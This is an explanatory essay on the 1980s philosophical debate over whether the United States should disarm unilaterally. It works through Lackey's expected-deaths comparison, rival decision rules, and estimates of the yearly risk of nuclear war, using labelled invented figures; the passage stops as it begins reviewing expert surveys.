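# Expected-value arguments for and against unilateral nuclear disarmament

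## The choice, its possible outcomes and how expected harm is counted

Unilateral nuclear disarmament means that one state gives up all its nuclear weapons whether or not its rival does. In the 1980s a small group of philosophers and political theorists debated whether the United States should do this even if the Soviet Union stayed armed. They compared the expected harm of disarming with that of keeping the weapons. This comparison requires estimates of how likely nuclear war is while both sides are armed, how likely Soviet conquest or coercion is if only the Soviet Union is armed, and how bad each of these would be. It also requires a rule for combining the estimates, and they disagreed about both the estimates and the rule.

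A state can give up nuclear weapons and still defend itself. McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, paired disarmament with non-nuclear defence, which might mean larger conventional forces, conscription or a territorial militia. He concluded that disarmament was better than the deterrence of his day, but left open the possibility that another option, such as a much smaller arsenal kept only to deter nuclear attack, might be better than both.

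### Deterrence, blackmail and domination

Deterrence is the policy of keeping nuclear weapons and threatening to retaliate with them, so that a rival does not attack. A Soviet leader who believes that an attack on the United States will end with Soviet cities in ruins has a strong reason not to order one. But that belief is reasonable only if enough American weapons would survive the attack to do the damage. In *Is Nuclear Deterrence Ethical and Legal?*, the historian of strategy Lawrence Freedman (2024) distinguishes a first strike, which tries to destroy the other side's means of retaliation, from a second strike, which is retaliation with whatever weapons the first strike missed. Strategists usually measured a second strike in people killed and industry destroyed. Once both superpowers could absorb a first strike and still do unacceptable damage in return, neither had an incentive to rush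 into an attack. Strategists called this condition mutual assured destruction, and missile submarines contributed most to it because an attacker could not count on finding them.

(A first strike is not the same as a first use. The philosopher Douglas Lackey (1985), in *Immoral Risks*, keeps "first strike" for strategic weapons; firing a nuclear artillery shell at an advancing army would be a first use.)

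Gregory Kavka's *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987) starts from a superpower, nation N, that sees the threat of retaliation as its only reliable protection against nuclear attack and against nuclear blackmail leading to world domination. N also knows that if the threat failed, carrying it out would kill many millions of innocent people and might wipe out humanity. N therefore intends to retaliate if attacked, even though it would then have conclusive moral reasons not to.

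Much of the moral writing on deterrence is about that oddity. Anthony Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), agreed that readiness for a second strike is what deters. He condemned deterrence largely because this readiness requires people in the chain of command to be willing to commit mass murder, and for Kenny it does not matter how unlikely they are ever to do it. The expected-value dispute mostly leaves this question aside. It belongs to what Lackey, reviewing Kenny's book, called a world-centred ethics, in which the aim is that there be as few murders as possible. Probabilities matter much less in an agent-centred ethics, where the aim is that each person not be a murderer.

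The case against disarming relies on nuclear blackmail, in which the armed state threatens or carries out a limited nuclear strike and demands concessions or surrender. The disarmed state cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons, so it may give in. McMahan thought this was probably the only way the Soviet Union could come to dominate the United States, since conventional forces could still defend the borders. The disputants used "domination" to mean Soviet control of the disarmed state and perhaps much of the rest of the world.

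McMahan used "nuclear war" only for extensive use of nuclear weapons with widespread destruction. If the Soviet Union destroyed an American city to force a surrender, he would count that among the possible harms of domination, along with any other small number of coercive strikes. That is reasonable, but "domination" then includes worse outcomes than readers might expect from the word.

### Why anyone was asking

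In December 1979 NATO ministers decided to deploy 108 Pershing II launchers and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, all new American weapons, in Europe. Mass protests followed. New weapons alone do not explain them, because the 1970s had seen plenty of new nuclear weapons and no comparable demonstrations, as Lackey (1986) points out in *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence*. He attributes the protests to a justified sense that the superpowers were growing more hostile. In 1979 Soviet troops had crossed their country's borders for the first time since 1968. American voters had then elected Ronald Reagan, who denounced the Soviets as a focus of evil, and senior members of his administration spoke of firing nuclear "shots across the bow" and of "prevailing" in a nuclear war. In June 1982, 700,000 people demonstrated in New York's Central Park. The following April, by Freedman's account,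 some 70,000 protesters formed a fourteen-mile chain in southern England from the air base at Greenham Common, where cruise missiles were due to arrive.

People could march against new missiles without wanting to scrap the old ones, but unilateral disarmament also had supporters, above all in Britain, where the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament had pressed the government to give up its nuclear weapons since the late 1950s. If Britain had done so, it would still have had a nuclear-armed ally in the United States. The philosophers took up the harder case of whether the United States itself should disarm unilaterally.

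In the popular debate, one side said "better red than dead" and the other said "better dead than red". McMahan thought this debate greatly oversimplified the issue, because every policy carried some chance of Soviet rule and some chance of nuclear war. The slogans rank these two outcomes but leave out how likely each policy makes them.

*Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy* (Lackey, 1984) reconstructs Bertrand Russell's argument from the late 1940s that a small one-sided nuclear war against the Soviet Union would be a lesser evil than the immensely larger two-sided war likely to come later. By the time of *Britain's Bomb* (1957), Russell was sympathetic to the plea that Britain disarm alone. In 1959, he questioned whether people who preferred no world to a Communist one had the right to impose that preference on everybody else (quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Distinguished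 Dissenter*).

The academic exchange began in 1980 with a paper by Kavka proposing the Disaster Avoidance Principle, a rule for choosers who can rank the probabilities and harms but not measure them. Lackey's "Missiles and Morals", published in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* in the summer of 1982, estimated that a two-sided war would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack. In 1983 the journal printed replies by the political theorist Russell Hardin and by Kavka, followed directly by Lackey's five-page answer, "Disarmament Revisited". McMahan's essay disputing Kavka's principle came out in 1986.

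### Counting expected harm

In *The Ethics of the Bomb*, Sinnott-Armstrong (1990) says the choice seems to be between a smaller risk of a greater harm and a greater risk of a smaller one. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a driver can take the motorway, with a 2 per cent chance of a three-hour delay, or the back roads, with a 30 per cent chance of a ten-minute delay. The expected delay, which is the average over a great many drives, is found by multiplying each possible delay by its probability. It is 0.02 × 180 = 3.6 minutes for the motorway and 0.30 × 10 = 3 minutes for the back roads. The back roads have a slightly lower expected delay, although they are much more likely to make the driver late.

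The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. Expected deaths are the special case in which the value is the number of people killed.

A superpower would give up its nuclear weapons at most once, so the average outcome over many trials is a weak reason for calculating expected harm. Lackey gives a different reason in a footnote to *Immoral Risks*. A dictator holds a hundred people prisoner and offers them two lotteries. In the first, he draws one of their names from a hat and executes that person. In the second, he draws a number from 0 to 99 and executes all hundred if it is 54. The first lottery brings one certain death and the second a 1 per cent chance of a hundred deaths, but each prisoner faces a 1 per cent risk in either. A prisoner thinking only of his own survival therefore has little reason to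 prefer one to the other, and counting expected deaths treats the lotteries as equal for the same reason. This doesn't settle whether a hundred deaths together are worse than a hundred separate deaths, which is a pressing question when the hundred are the whole population.

Two policies and two disasters give four probabilities:

| | Full-scale nuclear war (harm W) | Soviet domination (harm D) |
|---|---|---|
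| Keep the weapons | w1 | d1 |
| Give them up | w2 | d2 |

w1 is the probability of full-scale war if the United States keeps its weapons, and d2 is the probability of Soviet domination if it gives them up. All four probabilities have to cover the same period, because a small yearly risk becomes a large one over a century. McMahan, for example, speaks of the next thirty years. w2, the probability of full-scale war if the United States disarms, could be above zero because the Soviet Union could still fight China, or the United States could rearm.

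W and D stand for how bad the two outcomes are on a single scale, where zero means avoiding both disasters. Deaths are a convenient measure of W but a poor measure of D, because much of what people feared in Soviet rule was the loss of freedom. (Lackey avoids this problem by comparing deaths in a two-sided war with deaths in a one-sided attack, instead of with domination.) The table also simplifies the choice by leaving out a conventional war in Europe and anything else that might go wrong.

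The expected harm of keeping the weapons is w1 × W + d1 × D. The expected harm of giving them up is w2 × W + d2 × D. Disarming is better when the first sum is the larger. With the war terms on one side and the domination terms on the other, that becomes:

(w1 − w2) × W > (d2 − d1) × D

The first bracket is how much disarming lowers the chance of full-scale nuclear war. Multiplying it by W gives the expected harm that disarming prevents. The second bracket is how much disarming raises the chance of Soviet domination, and multiplying it by D gives the expected harm that disarming adds.

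If both brackets are positive, the condition gives a break-even ratio of (d2 − d1) / (w1 − w2), and disarming is better when W is more than that many times as bad as D. In an invented example, disarming cuts the chance of full-scale war from 10 per cent to 1 per cent and raises the chance of domination from 2 per cent to 29 per cent. The brackets are then 9 and 27 percentage points, so disarming is better if war is more than three times as bad as domination. If the chance of war under deterrence is instead 4 per cent, with everything else unchanged, the first bracket shrinks to 3 points and war has to be more than nine times as bad.

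McMahan saw this difficulty for his own side. Disarming cannot reduce the risk of war by more than the initial risk, so a low w1 limits the first bracket, while a low d1 leaves the second much room to grow. An opponent of deterrence therefore has good reason to argue that nuclear war is fairly likely under it. In one case, the comparison requires no figure for W or D. If disarming lowers the chance of war by at least as much as it raises the chance of domination, it has the lower expected harm as long as war is worse than domination.

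If giving up the weapons made full-scale war more likely, the first bracket would be negative, and a larger W would then count against disarming. Supporters of deterrence believed something close to this, since they thought the whole point of the weapons was to prevent nuclear war. How close depends on whether a Soviet attack on a disarmed America is counted as war or as part of the harm of domination. Kenny judged the aftermath of nuclear war to be an evil out of proportion to any political goal, which shows at most that W is far larger than D. He twice mentioned the objection that nuclear war is very unlikely with deterrence and a Soviet attack nearly certain without it. Lackey complained that Kenny never really answered this objection and instead replied that nobody knows the probabilities. Lackey thought it better to argue at length that such estimates are false.

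## Lackey's comparison of expected deaths

In "Missiles and Morals" (1982), Lackey argued on utilitarian grounds that American nuclear deterrence, in the form it then took, was morally unjustified. A utilitarian judges a policy only by its consequences and gives everyone's interests equal weight, so Soviet deaths count as much as American ones. This matters a great deal because many of those killed in a war between the superpowers would be Soviets killed by American weapons.

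The article compares three strategies. Under superiority, the United States keeps enough weapons for a second strike, seeks the ability to launch a first strike so effective that it need not fear retaliation, and threatens both kinds of strike. Under equivalence, it keeps its second strike, does not seek an effective first strike, and threatens only to retaliate. Under nuclear disarmament, it gives up the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

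Superiority is the hardest of these strategies to defend by expected deaths. A Soviet leader who thought the Americans were close to being able to destroy his missiles would have a reason to fire them while he still could. Equivalence avoids giving him that reason, so the case for disarmament has to show that it would lead to fewer expected deaths than Equivalence.

In his 1985 summary of the argument, Lackey reduced it to two policies, deterrence and unilateral nuclear disarmament, and compared the most likely kind of nuclear war under each. These were a full-scale war in which both sides fire under deterrence, and a one-sided Soviet attack under disarmament. He estimated that the full-scale war would kill fifteen times as many people. If lives are the main thing to count, deterrence is therefore the better policy only if full-scale war under deterrence is less than one-fifteenth as likely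 as a one-sided attack under disarmament. Lackey did not believe that it was, and so he condemned deterrence. Hardin and Kavka had disputed his view of the probabilities in their 1983 replies.

### The break-even ratio

Let N be the number of people a one-sided attack would kill, and let k be the factor by which full-scale war is deadlier, so that it would kill k × N people. As before, w1 is the chance of full-scale war if the United States keeps its weapons. Let a be the chance of a one-sided attack if it gives them up. The expected deaths are then:

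- with the weapons: w1 × k × N
- without them: a × N

Disarming is better when the top line is the larger. N is on both sides and cancels, which leaves:

a / w1 < k

So the break-even ratio of the probabilities is k, or fifteen on Lackey's estimate. This is the general condition from the previous section, with a one-sided attack in place of domination and two of the four probabilities set to zero. Setting them to zero assumes that a disarmed America never ends up in a full-scale nuclear war and that an armed America never suffers a one-sided attack.

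Lackey therefore had to defend only the two ratios, without saying how many people either war would kill or how likely either war was.

Some invented figures show what the ratio implies. Suppose a full-scale war would kill 150 million people, a one-sided attack would kill 10 million, and the chance of full-scale war under deterrence is 2 per cent over some period. Expected deaths under deterrence are then 0.02 × 150 million = 3 million. Expected deaths under disarmament are 10 million multiplied by the chance of an attack, which equals 3 million if that chance is 30 per cent. Disarming therefore has fewer expected deaths if the chance of an attack on a disarmed America over the same period is below 30 per cent.

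Now raise the chance of full-scale war to 8 per cent. Deterrence has 12 million expected deaths, while disarming cannot have more than 10 million even if the attack is certain. In general, once full-scale war under deterrence is likelier than 1 in 15, no probability of a one-sided attack can reverse the result. A supporter of deterrence who says that the Soviet Union would *obviously* attack a disarmed rival has still not won the argument. He also has to show that the chance of full-scale war under deterrence is below about 6.7 per cent. (The 10 million has to include every one-sided attack during the period. A disarmed state could be hit twice.)

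In a footnote to his 1985 paper, Lackey asks whether anyone could honestly believe that something like the superpower deterrence of his day would last more than 10,000 years without a catastrophe. Most people would say no, but that answer is too weak to settle whether disarming is better. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year would produce one catastrophe in that time on average, but the risk over thirty years is only 0.3 per cent. With a factor of fifteen, disarming is then better only if the chance of a one-sided attack over those thirty years is below 4.5 per cent. To pass the 1-in-15 threshold within thirty years, the yearly risk has to be about 1 in 435.

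In his 1986 review of Kenny, Lackey also described a case that favours deterrence. Nation A can cut the chance of a nuclear attack on itself from 90 per cent to 10 per cent, but only by building a Retaliation Machine that is sure to strike back. Nation A will never strike first. Lackey also stipulates that the total killed when the machine is used would not be substantially greater than the number killed in an attack on an A without one. He says many people would consider building the machine permissible.

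The result depends heavily on the last stipulation. If an attack would kill 10 million people either way, building the machine cuts expected deaths from 9 million to 1 million. But if retaliation and the war that follows bring the total to 150 million, as in the example above, the machine raises expected deaths from 9 million to 15 million, so it is the worse choice even though it prevents eight attacks out of nine. Since the machine makes an attack one-ninth as likely, it reduces expected deaths only if a war with retaliation is less than nine times as deadly as one without.

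### How much depends on the factor of fifteen

Estimates of a war that has never happened could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The table repeats the illustration with factors of 5, 15 and 50. Each entry is the probability of a one-sided attack above which deterrence has fewer expected deaths than disarmament.

| Chance of full-scale war under deterrence | Full-scale war 5 times as deadly | 15 times as deadly | 50 times as deadly |
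|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 25% |
| 2% | 10% | 30% | 100% |
| 5% | 25% | 75% | disarming always better |
| 10% | 50% | disarming always better | disarming always better |

With a factor of 50, disarming is better in most of these cases unless an attack is very likely. With a factor of 5, deterrence is better in many more of them. Someone who puts the chance of full-scale war at 2 per cent and of a one-sided attack at 15 per cent should disarm if the factor is 15 and keep the weapons if it is 5. Disarming is better even if a one-sided attack is certain once the chance of full-scale war exceeds 1 in 5 with a factor of 5, or 1 in 50 with a factor of 50.

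Whether fifteen is a reasonable estimate depends mostly on what the attacker wants. Suppose a full-scale war would kill 75 million people on each side. If the Soviet Union hit a disarmed America just as hard, it would still kill 75 million people, and disarming would save only the 75 million whom American retaliation would have killed, so the factor would be 2. For the factor to be fifteen, the attack on a disarmed America would have to kill about 10 million people, or 13 per cent of the American deaths in the full-scale war.

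There are good reasons to expect a smaller attack. A disarmed country has no missile silos or bomber bases to destroy. An attacker who wants a surrender also has some reason to leave the country able to surrender, and can stop attacking once it does. In the only one-sided nuclear attacks so far, the United States dropped two bombs on Japan in 1945, and Japan surrendered within a week of the second. But an attacker who feared that the United States would rearm might want to destroy its industry as well as frighten its government. In that case the factor could be far below fifteen.

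Nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, would raise the factor. The best-known studies of it came out in December 1983, after Lackey's article. In his 1985 footnote, Lackey supposes that nuclear winter would kill 200 million people outside the United States. If all of these deaths were in addition to the 150 million in the example, and a small one-sided attack started too few fires to cause nuclear winter, the factor would rise from 15 to 35.

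Comparing the *most likely* war under each policy also raises a technical problem, because expected deaths depend on the average over all possible wars, which can be far from the most likely case. Suppose nine in ten one-sided attacks would kill 10 million people, but one in ten would escalate and kill 100 million. The most likely attack still kills 10 million, but the average is 19 million. A war that kills 150 million is then only about 8 times as deadly as the average attack, and the break-even chance of an attack in the 2 per cent example falls from 30 per cent to 16 per cent.

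The same correction can help Lackey. If one full-scale war in ten killed a billion people and the rest killed 150 million, the average would be 235 million, and the factor would rise from 15 to 23.5. A defender of the factor of fifteen therefore has to address the unlikely wars, because they can contribute as much to expected deaths as the typical ones.

### Minimax and dominance

Knowt's *Notes on Douglas P. Lackey's 'Missiles and Morals'*, an unsigned study guide and so a much weaker source than Lackey himself, lists four rules of choice in the 1982 article: minimax, dominance, Kavka's Disaster Avoidance Principle and maximising expected value. According to the guide, Lackey held that all four favour disarmament. Minimax and dominance require no information about how likely each outcome is, so he might have been able to argue for disarmament without using probabilities.

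Under minimax, the chooser picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In the running example, the worst outcome of deterrence is a full-scale war with 150 million deaths, and the worst outcome of disarming is a one-sided attack with 10 million, so the chooser disarms.

But someone following minimax would also disarm if the chance of full-scale war under deterrence were one in a million and the attack on a disarmed America were certain. Expected deaths would then be 150 under deterrence and 10 million under disarmament, and it is hard to see why anyone should prefer disarmament. Lackey himself gave a reason to reject minimax in his review of Kenny. The policies are different ways of preventing nuclear war, he argued, so they should be compared by their chances of success, not by their worst outcomes.

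Minimax also stops favouring either policy if there is any chance, however small, that a disarmed United States would rearm and later fight a full-scale war, because both policies then have the same worst outcome. Nor does the rule help two people who disagree about which outcome is worst. McMahan offered the "crude generalization" that opponents of nuclear weapons tend to fear nuclear war more than they fear the Soviets, while supporters tend to fear the Soviets more. Someone who thinks Soviet domination is worse than nuclear war can use minimax to argue for keeping the weapons, if he believes that they would prevent domination.

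The dominance argument for disarming looks stronger. One option dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the rival does, and better in at least one case. If the Soviet Union does not attack, nobody dies in a nuclear war under either policy. If it does attack, fewer people die if the United States has no weapons to fire back. Disarming therefore seems to dominate keeping the weapons.

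The argument from dominance mistakenly treats the Soviet decision as the same whatever the United States does. The same reasoning would prove that a farmer should never buy a scarecrow, because he has wasted his money whether the birds come and eat the seed or stay away. But he buys it to make the birds less likely to come, and deterrence is likewise meant to make an attack less likely. The argument therefore works only if one already assumes that deterrence has no effect on the chance of attack.

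The expected-value argument does not need this assumption. It favors disarmament even if deterrence makes a Soviet attack less likely, or even fourteen times less likely when the factor is fifteen. But it requires Lackey to defend a view about the probabilities.

### What a count of deaths leaves out

Successful nuclear blackmail might kill nobody. If the Soviet Union threatened an American city and Washington gave in, a count of deaths would record no harm. Worse, the count makes disarmament look better the more readily the disarmed state surrenders, since a quick surrender keeps deaths low. Most supporters of deterrence saw such a surrender as the very outcome they wanted to avoid.

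Lackey knew that his fifteen-to-one comparison was incomplete. He explained in 1985 that he had measured the consequences only in lives because he considered lives the primary effects. He added that "Missiles and Morals" and his book *Moral Principles and Nuclear Weapons* (1984) also considered blackmail and many other consequences. According to a reading list in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Prof's Choice*, the book contains one of the strongest arguments from consequences against deterrence.

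He answered in part by questioning how much the weapons had achieved. According to Knowt, the 1982 article points out that American nuclear threats had not stopped the Soviet Union from acting in Hungary and Czechoslovakia. If the weapons had prevented little Soviet coercion, giving them up would permit little more of it. These examples are not very strong evidence, though, because both countries were already in the Soviet bloc, and a Soviet leader could reasonably doubt that an American president would risk nuclear war over either. Soviet actions there tell us little about what the Soviet Union would have done to an America that could not retaliate even for an attack on itself.

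Loss of liberty is harder to include in the calculation because there is no agreed way to convert it into deaths. *Deterrence and Deontology* raises the question of how sacrificing the lives of some number of people compares with preserving the liberty and independence of some other number. A reader who cares about liberty still has to account for it, even if only roughly.

Leaving out conventional war is a different kind of omission, because conventional war does cause deaths. If fear of nuclear war had kept the superpowers from fighting a conventional one, disarming might make such a war more likely. Knowt reports that, on Lackey's account, conventional forces had deteriorated as nuclear strategy advanced, which suggests that a state planning to disarm might have to rebuild its army first.

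Finally, a disarmed America might rearm, since it would still know how to build the bombs. If a crisis set off a race to rebuild them, the full-scale war that disarmament was supposed to rule out would become possible again.

These omissions do not all have to be large to matter. Return to the example in which deterrence carries a 2 per cent chance of a war that kills 150 million, for 3 million expected deaths. Suppose that disarming has these additional costs, with all the figures again invented:

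| Added by disarming | Assumption | Expected harm, in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail and loss of liberty | 5% more likely; as bad as 20 million deaths | 1 million |
| Conventional war | 5% more likely; kills 20 million | 1 million |
| Rearmament followed by full-scale war | 0.5% chance; kills 150 million | 0.75 million |

The additions total 2.75 million, leaving only 0.25 million of the original 3 million to offset the risk of a one-sided attack. For an attack that would kill 10 million people, disarming is now better only if the chance of attack is below 2.5 per cent, down from 30 per cent before the additions.

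If the chance of full-scale war under deterrence is 8 per cent instead, the same additions hardly change the result. Deterrence then has 12 million expected deaths, or 9.25 million after subtracting the additions, so disarming is better unless the chance of a one-sided attack is above 92.5 per cent. Lackey's conclusion can therefore hold even when much of what he left out is included, if full-scale war under deterrence is fairly likely. If its chance is only 1 or 2 per cent, modest harm from blackmail, conventional war and rearmament can be enough to make deterrence better.

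## How likely nuclear war is while both sides stay armed

Lackey's comparison requires some estimate of w1, the chance of full-scale war under deterrence. McMahan claimed, without giving a figure, that deterrence as then practised had a "significant probability" of leading to nuclear war within about thirty years. He gave five reasons.

### McMahan's five reasons and Waltz's reply

He began with counterforce weapons, which are accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles before launch. A state that wants to threaten missiles as well as cities needs the same weapons it would need for a first strike. Each side's purchases therefore endanger the other's ability to retaliate, and in a crisis both have a reason to fire first.

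Competition in research makes this worse, because neither side dares to let the other make a decisive discovery alone. McMahan's example is early work on missile defence, which led to missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads. One such missile can destroy several silos, so both sides had a new reason to fear a first strike as accuracy improved.

His third reason was that war could start by accident or mistake, most likely because one side launched in the false belief that it was under attack. He pointed out that false alarms were disturbingly frequent. His fourth reason was proliferation. The usual arguments for having a deterrent apply to any country, and each new arsenal frightens another country. China armed itself out of fear of the superpowers, India did so partly out of fear of China, and Pakistan was then trying to do the same out of fear of India. His last reason was that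 deterrence keeps two populations afraid of each other. Politicians exaggerate the enemy's wickedness to get money for weapons, and people may need to hate anyone they are threatening to annihilate. McMahan thought mutual fear and hatred were more likely than anything else to lead to war in the end.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought the risk of major war between nuclear states "approaches zero". *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation* (Rendall 2007) sets out the reasoning of Waltz and other nuclear optimists before attacking it. They argue that leaders start conventional wars because they can hope to win them. A leader who does not know whether he will lose one city or ten will not take that risk, even if he only suspects that the enemy will retaliate.

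The optimists also had answers to most of McMahan's reasons. They argued that a state needs only enough surviving weapons to do unacceptable damage, so it can ignore most of what its rival builds or invents. They also argued that nuclear weapons are cheaper than mass armies, so governments don't need to stir up hatred to pay for soldiers. Waltz was even willing to welcome some proliferation because he expected new nuclear states to become cautious too.

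Waltz's answer about arms races describes what sensible governments would do, but the superpowers kept building weapons long after such governments would have stopped. In 1964 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, estimated that about 400 weapons would kill a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy more than two-thirds of Soviet industry. By the 1980s the two sides had about 70,000 warheads between them, according to Katzenstein (2025) in *The Missiles of 1962*.

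Mistaken launches are a harder problem for the optimists. A false alarm leads to war by prompting a leader to decide to launch, so the risk remains even if, as the economist Thomas Schelling held, nuclear wars result from decisions rather than accidents. Waltz's argument depends on leaders choosing to be careful in order to save their cities, and a leader who believes that enemy missiles are already in the air no longer thinks being careful can save them.

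We can't estimate the size of the risk from McMahan's five reasons, because all of them could be correct whether the annual chance of war is 3 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

### How a yearly risk adds up

If the chance of war is p each year, the chance of no war in n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1 per cent a year, which Rendall considers a reasonable guess for the Cold War, the chance of war is about 26 per cent over 30 years and passes 50 per cent after 69 years.

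The danger of Soviet domination may be spread over time differently. It could be greatest soon after the United States disarms, when the Soviet Union has a new advantage and other countries have not yet reacted. Suppose, with invented figures, that keeping the weapons carries a 0.5 per cent chance of full-scale war every year, and that disarming ends this risk but brings a one-time 20 per cent chance of domination in the first few years.

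| Period considered | Chance of war if armed | Chance of domination if disarmed | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4.9% | 20% | 4.1 |
| 30 years | 14% | 20% | 1.4 |
| 100 years | 39% | 20% | 0.5 |

Someone who thinks war is three times as bad as domination should keep the weapons if he looks ten years ahead and give them up if he looks thirty years ahead. After about 45 years the chance of war exceeds the chance of domination, and disarming is better even for someone who thinks the two are equally bad. The yearly probabilities are the same throughout. (Whether people alive today should give so much weight to the next century is a separate matter.)

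A government does not have to commit to a policy for a hundred years, however. It can keep its weapons for ten years and then reconsider. Waiting makes sense if the danger of domination is likely to fall in the meantime, as it did when the Soviet Union ceased to exist in 1991. If nothing changes, waiting adds ten more years of war risk and leaves the danger of domination at 20 per cent.

The example also assumes that the danger of domination is temporary, but a disarmed state might face blackmail in any year. If the chance of domination were 2 per cent every year, the break-even ratio would fall only from 3.7 over ten years to 3.3 over thirty, so the choice of period would matter much less.

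The yearly chance of war also need not stay the same. If it started at 1 per cent and fell steadily, halving every ten years, the total chance of war would never exceed about 14 per cent, however long both sides stayed armed. Rendall's claim that nuclear war becomes nearly certain in the long run therefore requires, as he acknowledges, a risk that does not keep shrinking.

### What decades without nuclear war rule out

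In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called it a "statistical fact" that somebody would use nuclear weapons within ten years. Waltz mocked this prediction and suggested that fifty-odd years without nuclear war were enough to confirm that deterrence was stable. Rendall replied that the period was too short, because we could not tell whether the total risk over the previous half-century had been 15 per cent or 40 per cent.

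That is slightly too strong. Peace had an 85 per cent chance of lasting on the first assumption and a 60 per cent chance on the second, so the fact that it lasted favours the lower estimate of the risk of war, but only by a factor of 1.4.

The same calculation works for yearly risks. The next table covers two periods, one ending in the year of McMahan's essay and the other in 2026. Both start in 1955, which the electrical engineer Martin Hellman considers the start of the era of nuclear deterrence.

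| Yearly risk | Chance of war in 30 years | Chance of no war, 1955–1986 | Chance of no war, 1955–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 97% | 93% |
| 1% | 26% | 73% | 49% |
| 3% | 60% | 39% | 12% |
| 10% | 96% | 4% | 0.06% |

A common statistical test rejects a hypothesis if the observed outcome would have had less than a 5 per cent chance under it. By this test, the years without nuclear war up to 1986 rule out only yearly risks above about 9 per cent. Extending the period to 2026 rules out yearly risks above about 4 per cent, but roughly half of the years in it came after the Soviet collapse and provide little evidence about how dangerous the 1980s were.

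Below those limits, the record barely helps to distinguish one estimate from another. Someone who in 1986 thought annual risks of 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent equally likely should have moved to odds of about 57 to 43 in favour of the lower figure. Over thirty years, the lower figure gives a 3 per cent chance of war and the higher one 26 per cent, a difference easily large enough to reverse the comparison with disarmament. The record is also consistent with Waltz's near-zero risk, but gives it no particular support over 0.1 per cent.

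### Near misses

To learn more than this from the past, we have to look at the years in which war nearly happened. Hellman compares each year to a coin toss, with heads for nuclear war. We learn only a little about the coin from sixty-six tails in a row, but we learn something more if on one toss it stood on its edge and leaned both ways before falling.

The clearest case is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, reportedly ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo for firing. Soviet procedure required three senior officers to agree, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded Savitsky to surface instead. *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Scouras, ed., 2021), a Johns Hopkins study, describes this as perhaps the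 most serious incident of the crisis. The Soviets also had battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba to use against an invasion. Kennedy and most of his advisers, none of whom knew about these weapons, had at first favoured air strikes followed by an invasion.

Americans learned of the battlefield weapons in 1992 and of the submarine incident in 2002, so the philosophers who argued about w1 in the 1980s didn't know about either.

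Such stories are difficult to turn into probabilities. For the submarine, Hellman suggests about 25 per cent, because one of the two officers involved wanted to use the torpedo. A count of two people is very weak evidence. Although the torpedo came close to being fired, one could also say that the three-officer rule worked, since it existed to stop a frightened captain from starting a war.

People who lived through the crisis disagreed just as much. Kennedy put the odds that the Soviets would go to war at between 1 in 3 and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, estimated in 1988 that the risk of nuclear war had been no more than 1 in 100.

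Hellman's chapter in Scouras's study covers probabilistic risk assessment, a method engineers use for nuclear reactors and spacecraft. It breaks a disaster into a chain of steps and estimates how likely each step is once the previous one has happened. In the 2000 Concorde crash, for example, a tire burst, debris from it ruptured a fuel tank, and the fuel caught fire. No Concorde had crashed before, but the fleet's tires had failed far more often than those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a tank. Engineers could therefore have seen the danger from the first two steps. Hellman wants to treat crises between nuclear powers as the early steps of such a chain.

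He admits that his estimate is much simpler than a full analysis, which would take far more research. He thinks a yearly risk of 10 per cent is too high, since the world had survived 66 years. He thinks 0.1 per cent is too low, because deterrence could then last about a thousand years before a catastrophe became likely. At one major crisis every 66 years, there would be about fifteen crises like Cuba in that time, and he expects at least one of them to end in nuclear war. He therefore estimates the risk at 1 per cent to the nearest power of ten, meaning anything from a third of a per cent to 3 per cent.

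Hellman's lower limit of 0.1 per cent a year depends almost entirely on how dangerous Cuba was. At that rate, the chance of war in a thousand years is about 63 per cent. One such crisis every 66 years would mean about fifteen in that time, and each would need about a 6 per cent chance of ending in war to produce that much risk. Kennedy's odds would put the risk at 0.5 to 0.8 per cent a year, while Bundy's 1 in 100 would put it at 0.015 per cent, well below Hellman's limit. Some risk would come from outside major crises, which would raise both figures. Kennedy's odds were also for war and did not specify nuclear war, although Scouras thinks a Soviet attack would very probably have turned nuclear.

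Hellman uses "nuclear war" and "full-scale nuclear war" interchangeably, even though he accepts that a nuclear war might stay limited. But Lackey's comparison depends on the chance of full-scale nuclear war, which can only be the same as or lower than the chance of any nuclear war.

Katzenstein doubts that a probability can describe the situation. He distinguishes risk, which people can calculate, from uncertainty, which they cannot, and argues that deterrence theorists have paid too little attention to uncertainty. In 1962 the United States had about seventeen times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. He argues that if both leaders had been calculating as deterrence theory assumes, Khrushchev would not have put missiles in Cuba and Kennedy would have taken larger risks to remove them. He thinks the crisis ended because both men came to dread a war that neither had chosen. This gives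 some support to Waltz, who expected fear to make leaders careful, but Khrushchev and Kennedy became careful only after they were in the crisis.

Someone deciding whether to disarm still has to act on some view of the danger. Katzenstein himself considers it not unreasonable to assume, as the forecaster Nate Silver does, that large-scale nuclear war has a probability of about 0.35 per cent a year, which comes to about 10 per cent over thirty years.

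### Asking experts

Several researchers have asked people who study the subject. *Expert Political Judgment*, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, reported on surveys from 1988 and 1997. In 2005 the office of Senator Richard Lugar polled specialists in non-proliferation and national security. *PS21 survey experts see increased risk of nuclear war* (2015), from the Project for Study of the 21st Century, gave estimates from fifty national security experts. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 added "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests.

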